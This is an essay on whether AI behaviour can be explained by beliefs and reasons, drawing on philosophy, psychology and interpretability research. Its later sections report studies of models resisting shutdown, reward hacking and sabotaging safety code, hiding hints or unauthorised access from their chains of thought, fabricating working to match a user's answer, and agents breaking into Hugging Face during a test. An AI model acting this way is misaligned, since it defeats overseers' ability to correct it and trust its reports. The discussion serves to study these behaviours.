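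The planned rhymes raise the same kind of problem about intention. Iwan Williams has argued that a model's plan for a line isn't quite an intention, partly because the word it doesn't choose still influences what it writes. Someone with an intention has normally stopped weighing the alternatives. Friedman and Duede answer that people often keep a second choice open and let it affect how they pursue the first. A traveller who intends to catch the last train may still pack so that she can walk home if she misses it. On this view, the model could intend to write "rabbit" even though "habit" is also active.

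It doesn't show that the model has one either. The traveller with a second choice differs from an undecided one in what she does when things change. If the train is cancelled, for example, she walks home instead of standing on the platform wondering what to do. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to watch how a model behaves across many kinds of conversation before they can say what its internal states are.

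## Explaining AI behaviour by beliefs and reasons

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained a neural network to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They chose the photographs to produce a bad classifier, and the network learned to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. It is natural to say that the snow was its reason. People who agree on everything the network did can still disagree about whether that is true, and about whether anything similar is true of a language model.

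### Snow as a reason

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli, 2022) treats the wolf classifier as a very pure case of explanation by beliefs. The network believes that snow indicates a wolf and that this picture has snow in it, so it concludes that the animal is a wolf. Anyone who knows about wolves can see that this is a bad reason and reject the decision without looking at the network's weights.

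Zerilli is mainly concerned with people affected by a machine's decisions, such as prisoners whose risk of reoffending is scored by a program before a parole hearing. He argues that an explanation by beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as the explanation is short and predicts what the system will do. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that swayed most of the members. They don't ask for scans of the members' brains, even though brains are at least as hard to understand as neural networks. Zerilli thinks that if we accept this kind of explanation from human officials, we should normally accept it from machines that do the same job.

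Zerilli's main example is a parole network with 80 inputs. The facts about a prisoner and the generalisations the network learned in training serve as its beliefs. Suppose it rates prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 on a ten-point scale. We can then predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 as low-risk. If we learn instead that it counts Hispanic heritage against prisoners, they have grounds for a legal challenge. Its only desire is the goal of assigning a score, which Zerilli concedes is trivial next to its beliefs. He claims only that something in the network plays the same role as beliefs in predicting what it does, not that it literally has beliefs.

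He also accepts that some decisions need a deeper explanation. One hospital's AI system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. They did well because the hospital had been treating them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system "believed" asthma was a good sign couldn't tell whether to trust it.

A parole network that uses age and criminal history but has no information about race is a more awkward case. Race is correlated with both, so an explanation that cites race might predict the network's scores quite well. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable. Davidson would object that it cites something the network didn't use, just as it would be wrong to explain a poisoning by pity if the poisoner acted from greed. Zerilli himself says that the factors cited in an explanation must actually have influenced the outcome,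 and accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that they did.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the comparison with human officials. An official who tells an applicant that her income is too low will feel some pressure to apply the same rule to the next applicant, so giving the reason makes his later decisions easier to predict. When researchers report that an image classifier relied on snow, their report does not change how it sorts the next picture.

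### Further questions

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) asks whether a robot can have motivating reasons, which are considerations that it takes to favour what it does and acts on. If Sandis misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence but isn't his reason for staying away. A robot's programming and surroundings likewise explain what it did, but they don't settle whether it can act for a motivating reason. Sandis thinks this question matters if machines are to make important decisions for us.

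Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli's view fails on either of the main accounts of what reasons explanations are. If such explanations cite causes or dispositions, some state of the network must amount to its taking snow to count in favour of "wolf", and Graff finds it unclear how any state could. If they show a decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own point of view, then whoever offers one should be able to answer further questions about that point of view. A park ranger who said "because of the snow" could add that wolves come down to the snowfields in winter, and that she is watching for them because there are sheep nearby. For the classifier there is nothing to add, because it has no concern with wolves or sheep. Graff concludes that these explanations are better understood as causal, and that talk of reasons may lead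 users to rely on such systems too much. (Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, recommends the opposite change, from causal explanations to reasons.)

Paul Boghossian proposes a related requirement for reasoning, known as the "taking condition". As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, it holds that someone draws a conclusion from premises only if she takes the premises to justify it. Many philosophers think this is too strict, because it would rule out unconscious reasoning and reasoning by most animals. A dog that runs to the door when it hears its lead come off the hook seems to run for a reason, though it presumably has no beliefs about justification.

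Graff's objection is convincing for the wolf classifier. A chatbot is a harder case because it will keep answering questions about why it said something, though its answers may be inaccurate.

### Beliefs and desires in chatbots

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein start from what theories of belief and desire require. Nearly all of them require internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They think there is strong evidence that language models have such representations, much of it from probes and interventions on activations. They are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act. A model has desires only if its replies are stable enough to be best explained as pursuing some goal, and its replies can change with the wording of a question. They find the evidence from how models play games suggestive but not decisive.

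Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder argument, as Millière and Buckner describe it. They start from the fact that we say a chatbot answered our question, and mean it literally. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are right that the chatbot answered, it must have both. But ordinary speech is weak evidence here, since people also say that a cash machine refused their card.

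At the other extreme, Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have raised the problem that models can apparently introduce new names for things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture drawn with keyboard characters. It is hard to see how a new name could refer to anything if nobody intended it to. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, deliberately adopts the theory most favourable to language models and still credits them with only a limited range of mental states.

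Simon Goldstein and Lederman defend *interpretationism* in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance, and its advantage is that researchers can test it. Roger Scruton thought no such test could show what its supporters want it to show.

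### The woman on the screen

In *My Brain and I*, Scruton (2014) describes a computer that displays a picture of a woman by turning a digital file into pixels. We can describe everything the machine does in terms of its hardware and algorithm without mentioning the woman, who plays no part in how it works. Scruton says we have "neither the need nor the right" to describe the machine as seeing or thinking. He grants Dennett that it may be useful to talk of what a thermostat thinks, but we know how to replace such talk with a plain description of the thermostat and, with a little more difficulty, can do the same for a computer. He says the replacement loses something when we apply it to a person. A complete account of the brain's information processing would describe what goes on when people think but would leave out their thoughts, just as a list of the pixels in an image of Botticelli's *Birth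 of Venus* leaves out Venus.

The display program suits Scruton's argument because it runs the same instructions whatever picture the file contains. The wolf classifier's output, by contrast, depends on what is in the picture. Two photographs that it labels "wolf" may have no pixels in common, and we describe what they share by mentioning snow. Similarly, we explain why a language model switched its answer from Austin to Sacramento by saying that researchers replaced its features for Texas with features for California.

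Someone could still describe either network entirely in numbers. Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for such systems. We can see every operation, but a list of the operations doesn't tell us how the network reaches its decisions. The designers of the display program wrote its algorithm and can explain it line by line. Nobody wrote an algorithm for recognising wolves or completing sentences about Dallas, so we have no such explanation to use in place of talk of snow and Texas. Scruton's claim that we don't need such language is therefore wrong for trained networks.

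He might still say that we have no right to it, because the activations are about Texas only for the people who read them. A possible answer comes from theories of representation that Millière and Buckner survey. Many philosophers think a state can be about something, and so be wrong about it, if it has a function acquired through a history of selection. Training is such a history, because it keeps the adjustments that lead to better answers. It is disputed whether learning to predict text can give a state the function of tracking Texas, and not just the word "Texas". Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think later training can do this when it rewards factual accuracy.

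Scruton's own remarks about the brain raise a bigger problem. He says that with a complete account of the brain, we could stop using intentional language to describe its workings, just as we can with the thermostat. If being describable without intentional language shows that a computer has no thoughts, it should also show that we have none.

So the difference must lie elsewhere, and Scruton spends the rest of the essay looking for it in the first person. People know some of their own states without observing themselves, and they hold one another to account by asking for and giving reasons. This version of his argument holds up. Chatbots say "I", but Scruton observes that neuroscience could explain why an organism says that word without giving the word any content. Facts about training might explain a chatbot's "I" in the same way, since it learned the word from text by people who were talking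 about themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot is a person who can answer for what it does, but not to refuse to predict its behaviour from its beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

A researcher can ask a language model, in separate conversations, how likely it is that a 70-year-old man without diabetes has chronic kidney disease, whether a doctor should screen him for it, and whether to accept a bet that he has it. If the model has a degree of belief about whether the man has the disease, a single number should account for all three answers, but no single number will if the model fits each answer to the wording of the question.

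Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this. They didn't demand perfect consistency, which people don't have either. They assumed that a model has one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case, and that the chance of its answering yes to a given question is

logit Pr(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each question has its own *a* and *b*, which are the same for every patient. Because *b* must be positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Suppose *a* is 3 and *b* is 2. The model then says yes about 20% of the time when *z* is 0.1, half the time when *z* is about 0.18, and about 79% of the time when *z* is 0.3. The formula's simplicity matters because one number could encode any behaviour if the formula were complicated enough.

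They asked sixteen questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and asked for a number, one of five ranges or a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked what to do, and the remaining twelve consisted of four problems, each put in three ways. One of the four went roughly like this:

| Framing | Question |
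|---|---|
| Threshold | Should he be screened, if the rule is to screen anyone with at least a 10% chance of the disease? |
| Bet | Would you bet on his having the disease, to gain 9 points if he has it and lose 1 if he doesn't? |
| Cost of mistakes | Should he be screened, if missing the disease is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy man? |

Anyone who is indifferent to risk and puts the man's chance above 10% should say yes to all three. The other problems used thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

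Smolin and Wilder put these questions to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using about 500 cases in each of three fields. The patients came from an American health survey. In the second field, the models judged a player in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they forecast which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher average result. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse.

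They measured success mainly by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers per case or a more flexible curve made almost no difference.

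The researchers then made the test harder by fitting the formula on two of the framings and predicting answers to the third, or fitting it on two fields and predicting answers in the other. For the most capable models, the predictions were still highly accurate even for a new framing in a new field. For weaker models, they were much less accurate. Weaker models also needed a different degree of confidence for the same decision depending on the framing, and were often more reluctant when the decision was framed as a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

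This partly answers Friedman and Duede's objection that probes can't separate belief from acceptance, which changes with the stakes. In these questions the stakes changed while the evidence about the patient stayed the same, and in the best models one *z* accounted for all the answers. That is how a belief should behave, although the stakes were only imaginary points.

It is less clear whether the belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per field, and gave five probabilities after each passage. For a single case, about half of the variation in these probabilities depended on which passage came before them. So part of what we would call the model's opinion about a patient comes from its training and is shared by all its conversations, and part is formed within a single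 conversation.

The main result proves little about minds. Suppose a hospital's risk formula turns a patient's age and blood pressure into a probability, then compares it with whatever threshold the doctor enters. That probability would predict all the formula's decisions perfectly, yet few people would say that the formula believed anything. An interpretationist can accept that it has a very simple belief, or can require a richer pattern of behaviour. Either way, a high score in this test can't settle whether a system has beliefs unless one is already an interpretationist. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results.

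We also can't learn the model's reasons from *z*. It might be 0.2 for our patient because he is 70, or because of an accident in how the survey recorded his income, and the model would give the same sixteen answers either way. The questions also supplied the goals by stating the costs and payoffs, so the experiment tests whether models have stable beliefs when they are given goals. To find out what a model is acting on, we have to change something that might be its reason and see whether its answers change.

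### Unclear orders or self-preservation?

In 2025 researchers at Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. The researchers had instructed the models to allow this, but OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. Many people took this as a sign that AI systems were starting to protect themselves.

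Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The model had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and nobody had told it which mattered more. They made two changes to the experiment, which they ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Change | If it resists to keep running | If it resists to finish the problems | Result |
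|---|---|---|---|
| Say that allowing the shutdown comes first, even if the problems are unfinished | Probably still resists | Stops resisting | Stopped resisting |
| Ask it to shut itself down partway through a task | Resists | Complies | Always complied |

The clearer instruction also ended the resistance in o3 and o4-mini. This alone wouldn't rule out self-preservation, because a soldier who is afraid to die may still obey a firm enough order. The request to shut down partway through a task is a better test, because it removes the conflict between instructions but leaves any wish to keep running as strong as before. Gemini complied every time. This is like asking whether the poisoner would have put his bottle away if he had heard that Charles had changed his will.

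The result doesn't extend to every model. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish (2025) of Palisade continued the work in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, which they later expanded to more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. How often they did so depended on how clear and emphatic the instruction was, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation. It also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the *system prompt*, where developers put standing instructions. This is odd if the models were weighing their instructions, because those in the system prompt should normally carry more weight.

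Both sides of this dispute explain the behaviour by what the model was trying to do. The experiments help to choose between these explanations, but they don't test either against an explanation based on the model's activations. The reason-like explanation was useful here because it helped the researchers identify which sentence to rewrite.

### The same trick with permission

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues changed how a model's training presented *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a trick without doing the task. On a programming exercise, for example, a model can make its program quit early with the signal for success, so that the tests seem to have passed. The researchers gave a model texts that described such tricks, then trained it on exercises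 where the tricks worked.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

They then repeated the training with a line added to the prompt that presented the tricks as acceptable. The model still used them more than 99% of the time, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic compared this to a party game such as Werewolf, in which lying is part of the rules and doesn't usually make people less honest outside the game.

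The model learned the same tricks in both cases, so an explanation that mentioned only the act would miss this difference. The cases differed in whether using the tricks went against what the developers wanted. The researchers suggest that a model's initial training text links cheating with other bad conduct, so that training it to cheat strengthens the whole group, and that permission breaks the link. There must also be an explanation in terms of changes to the weights, but it is hard to see how studying a table of those changes would have led anyone to think of adding that line.

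The permission influenced what behaviour the model acquired, but it was not one of the model's reasons in the later tests. The line appeared only during training, so the model couldn't have been taking it into account when it left the safety code alone. Similarly, a woman may be honest because of how her parents treated her small lies when she was five, but her reason for handing back a lost wallet is that it belongs to someone else.

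### When to stop looking for reasons

Anthropologists have long studied behaviour that seems to make no sense. E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that when a granary fell on people sitting in its shade, the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft. They knew that termites had eaten the supports, but used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell just when those people were underneath. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, argue that methods from the social sciences can also help with language models, which have impressive abilities but sometimes behave in apparently irrational ways. They favour pragmatic methods that allow for several kinds of explanation, and think these can help us judge when behaviour really is irrational and is better explained in some other way.

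Continuing to look for a reason helped to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, which looked like rebellion but was probably closer to excessive diligence. This approach was not useful for early chatbots' trouble with spelling. They often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. A false belief about the word could explain this answer, but it doesn't help to predict what they would say about other words. It is more useful to know that a language model receives text in chunks of several letters, so it doesn't directly receive the letters it has to count.

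An explanation by reasons may fail because the system responded badly to its reasons or because it never had any. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls things *arational* if standards of rationality don't apply to them, as with toasters. Someone with contradictory beliefs is *irrational*, since the standards apply to him and he fails to meet them. If a language model is irrational, pointing out a contradiction in its beliefs should sometimes lead it to give up one of them. If it is arational, it has nothing to correct, although the complaint might still change its output.

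We can give up on explaining behaviour by reasons too late as well as too early, because almost any behaviour can look rational if we invent a suitable desire. Smolin and Wilder note that the weaker models' reluctance to bet might be an aversion to risk. That would be a good explanation if the same aversion predicted their bets on patients, werewolves and experiments. If we needed a different aversion for each field, we would only be restating the models' answers as desires.

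*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes models whose behaviour seems too inconsistent to explain by desires. After extra training on narrow sets of examples, the models contradicted themselves when asked the same questions repeatedly. In one answer, a model trained on reward hacks said that it aimed to assert its dominance and take control of any system it was part of. In another, it denied having any hidden goals, then described a secret "Omega Protocol" that sometimes led it to put keeping users engaged above accuracy. The second answer was probably not a lie to protect the aim in the first, since a model with something to hide would hardly have mentioned the protocol. The examples the model was trained on are probably a better guide to what it will say next than any of the goals it claims to have.

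## When stated reasons are wrong, in people and in AI systems

People also give inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour, usually without lying. When asked why they did something, they believe the answer that comes to mind. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists showed that such answers are sometimes false, and researchers now check AI systems' accounts of themselves in much the same way.

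### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone said it hadn't mattered when asked about it directly.

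In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected that pair to make students more likely to say "Tide". Across eight cues of this kind, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

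Those students may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the cue may have been necessary but not sufficient, and that something else, such as a mother's preference, may have been the more important cause. About half the students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, but nobody can tell which ones because the effect is visible only in averages.

An older experiment by Norman Maier comes closer to showing that particular individuals were wrong about their own reasons. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord moving. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. One psychology professor said that the solution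 had come to him with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had already shown to be no help. All of them said the twirling had helped them and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people in such cases apply a common theory about what usually causes what, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. Under that theory, people choose stockings for the quality of the knit, not their position on a table. If this is right, outsiders who know only the theory should give the same answers as the people themselves.

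Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers judged her on four qualities, then said how each fact had affected their judgments. Observers who hadn't read the application guessed how such facts would affect them. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

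| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses | Readers' reports compared with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98). On the other qualities, both groups were badly wrong, and the readers did no better than the observers. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report is no evidence of self-knowledge unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. That is a fair rule about evidence, but a reader may have remembered the right answer even if an observer could guess it.

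These numbers are less reliable than they look, because each correlation compares only five averages, and an average can hide readers who knew exactly what had influenced them. Critics who reanalysed the study found signs that readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

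A newer criticism, from *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that the studies asked people about the wrong thing. The paper argues that sceptics confuse a mental process with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. For instance, a shopper might know that she picked a pair because it looked sheerer, without knowing that it looked sheerer because she had come to it last. Her stated reason would be true, but she would be wrong to deny that position affected her choice. This is a good defence of the shoppers, since nobody recorded how the stockings looked to them, but it is weaker for those of Maier's subjects who named a hint that hadn't helped.

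### The wrong photograph

By the late 1980s this line of research had stalled. Peter White wrote in 1987 that the original proposal could not yet be tested, partly because nobody could say what "introspective access" was or how much of it went into a report. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, quote his verdict and reply that researchers lacked a good comparison. To recognise a made-up reason, researchers needed cases in which they knew the reason was made up.

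In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to give mistaken reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the person to explain the choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

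People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces were quite unlike than when they were fairly similar. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose the woman in the photo for her dark hair. Independent raters, who didn't know which trials were which, found these explanations as detailed, confident and emotional as those of real choices.

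In the later study, Johansson and colleagues collected 391 usable explanations from 80 participants and compared the wording by computer. They again found very few differences between explanations of real and switched choices.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to say so. People may also have been answering a slightly different question. Someone who says "she has nice eyes" may be telling the truth about what he likes in the face before him. But "I chose her because of her dark hair" is a claim about the past, and it is false if he chose the blonde. Others who missed the switch instead described the face they had really chosen, saying for example that she was smiling while they held a photograph of a woman who wasn't.

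People's reasons for their real choices sound just like the made-up ones, so we can't pick out the false explanations by how they sound. But the result doesn't show that the reasons for real choices are made up too.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

Some dramatic false explanations come from people who have had the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain cut, usually to treat epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. It sees what is to the right of where the eyes are looking, and the right half sees what is to the left. After the operation, researchers can therefore show a picture only to the half that can't speak.

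In 1978 Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a patient, P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a shovel. When they asked why, he answered using his left hemisphere, which hadn't seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

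The case of P.S. is poor evidence about how often healthy people make up reasons. Few people have had this operation, and researchers have studied even fewer in this way. The speaking half of his brain had also lost a source of information that most people have. But his case clearly shows how a person can give a sensible reason for a movement that had another cause.

The experimenters knew that P.S.'s reason was false because they had chosen what each half of his brain would see. Similarly, Johansson's group knew which photograph a participant had pointed to. No one could have found these mistakes by listening carefully to P.S., or by asking whether a shovel is useful in a chicken shed. If, as Davidson argued, the reason for which someone acted is the one that caused the action, then it takes evidence about causes to show that a stated reason is wrong, however good or bad a reason it is.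 The same kind of evidence can also show that people are right, as it did when the women in the job study explained their judgments of intelligence.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Researchers can compare a language model's stated reason with a partial record of the computation behind its answer. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that 36 + 59 = 95, and found two paths operating in parallel.

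1. On the rough path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a total ending in 5.
3. The two results combine. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

They then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schoolchildren learn to add this way, but the tracing had shown a different method. When the researchers traced the conversation that included this question, they found the same features behind the "95".

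The exact path is also active when nobody has asked for a sum, such as when the model has to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's founding ended in 9, and 6 plus 9 is 15, so the year of volume 36 must end in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that these features do the adding.

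It is weaker evidence that no carrying takes place, because the method captures only part of what happens in a model and could have missed a step that carries the 1. Other models may add in other ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. A helix rises as it turns, so it can record both roughly how big a number is and where it falls in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits. They propose that the models add by combining turns, much like moving the hand of a clock. That may be another description of something like Haiku's two paths or a different method, but it doesn't involve carrying a 1 either.

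The model's explanation is partly right. Haiku does have a path that takes 6 and 9 and produces a final digit of 5, and the schoolbook method does show that 95 is correct. Wittgenstein thought that a pupil could give this kind of after-the-fact justification as his reason, even if he had acted automatically. But the question was how the model *got* the answer, and "carried the 1" appears to be a false account of that.

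Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text. It learned to add because training kept whatever weight changes improved its predictions, and nothing required its explanation to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson similarly said that people explain themselves with theories they share with everyone else.

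### Working written before the answer

Psychologists who defended verbal reports against Nisbett and Wilson often recommended having people think aloud while they work, because people who explain themselves afterwards forget things and fill in the gaps. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud. The model writes it before the answer and then uses it as part of the input for computing the answer, so it might seem more reliable than Haiku's remark about carrying.

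In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a test much like the stocking experiment on GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. They gave the models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and the models chose A more often. In another version, the question included a user's guess, and the models chose that answer more often. Such biases lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning supported the biased answer with arguments about the question itself. The researchers checked 426 of these explanations, and only one mentioned the bias.

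In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the hint was a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

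Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. Training that rewarded right answers on hard problems made a model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off below 30% on both sets of test questions. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

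These rates are for models from early 2025, and current models may do better or worse. The test also detects omissions, which aren't always falsehoods. A model that cites three facts about chemistry and leaves out the professor may have used the chemistry too. Models can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. When a problem is too long for a model to solve without written working, its real reasons should be more likely to appear in the text.

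Tracing can sometimes show which kind of case one is looking at. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4, but the cosine is actually about 0.755. The tracing showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers changed the number the user suggested, the written working changed to arrive at the new one. On a similar problem that used the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, it wrote 8 whatever the user suggested.

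In the cosine problem, the chain of thought is related to the answer but reverses the order of the reasoning. The model writes as though it calculated the cosine and got 4 from it, when it actually chose a value for the cosine that would give 4. Someone who read only the text could easily miss this. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they had a clear guess about what they would find, and that such a case would be harder to detect without one.

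### Can a model report its own states?

Models may still have some access to their own states. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and almost never claimed to notice anything when he had added nothing. This meets Nisbett and Wilson's demand that a report be better than an outsider's guess, because the conversation gave an observer no clue to the concept.

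Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the trick with the photographs. He asked the model for a word that came to mind on reading a sentence about a crooked painting, and put the unrelated word "bread" into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", the model usually said it was an accident, whereas most of Johansson's participants accepted the switch. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. So the model's answer depended on its earlier state, as a real report of an intention should, but tampering with that state could make the answer wrong.

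Sometimes a model gives a false account because training has taught it to hide something. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Samuel Marks and others had trained to get high scores from a *reward model*, a program that scores replies during training. Its training data included invented documents about the biases of such programs, for example that they gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it concealed its motives when people asked.

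One feature for these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the subject. When the researchers suppressed it and a few related features, the chance that the model would start an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In another test, the model answered a question about law schools and added a reminder to call the emergency services in 42% of its replies. Suppressing the features cut this to 6%. The bias features played only a small part when the model was asked for the best ingredient in a soup. It said "chocolate" mostly through other paths that looked like habit, though suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". A person like this would have both a motive for adding chocolate and a habit of doing so, and her explanation would be incomplete if she named only one.

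### A motive read from transcripts

Outside the laboratory, investigators often have little evidence besides what a system wrote and did. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, not stealing the answers.

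METR inferred this from transcripts of the agents' work. The inference is stronger if the agents wrote about the scorer when they had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. But Chen's results show that a written chain of thought can omit the decisive factor, and where agents read one another's messages, one agent's stated purpose can spread to the others. The two motives are also hard to separate, since an agent might study a scoring program in order to get a high score without doing the task. The agents' behavior can help when their words are unclear, because an agent that wanted the answers should stop looking once it has them, while one that wanted to understand the scorer should continue. Rerunning the task with agents that received a full description of the scorer at the start would be an even better test.

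### Predicting, narrating and explaining

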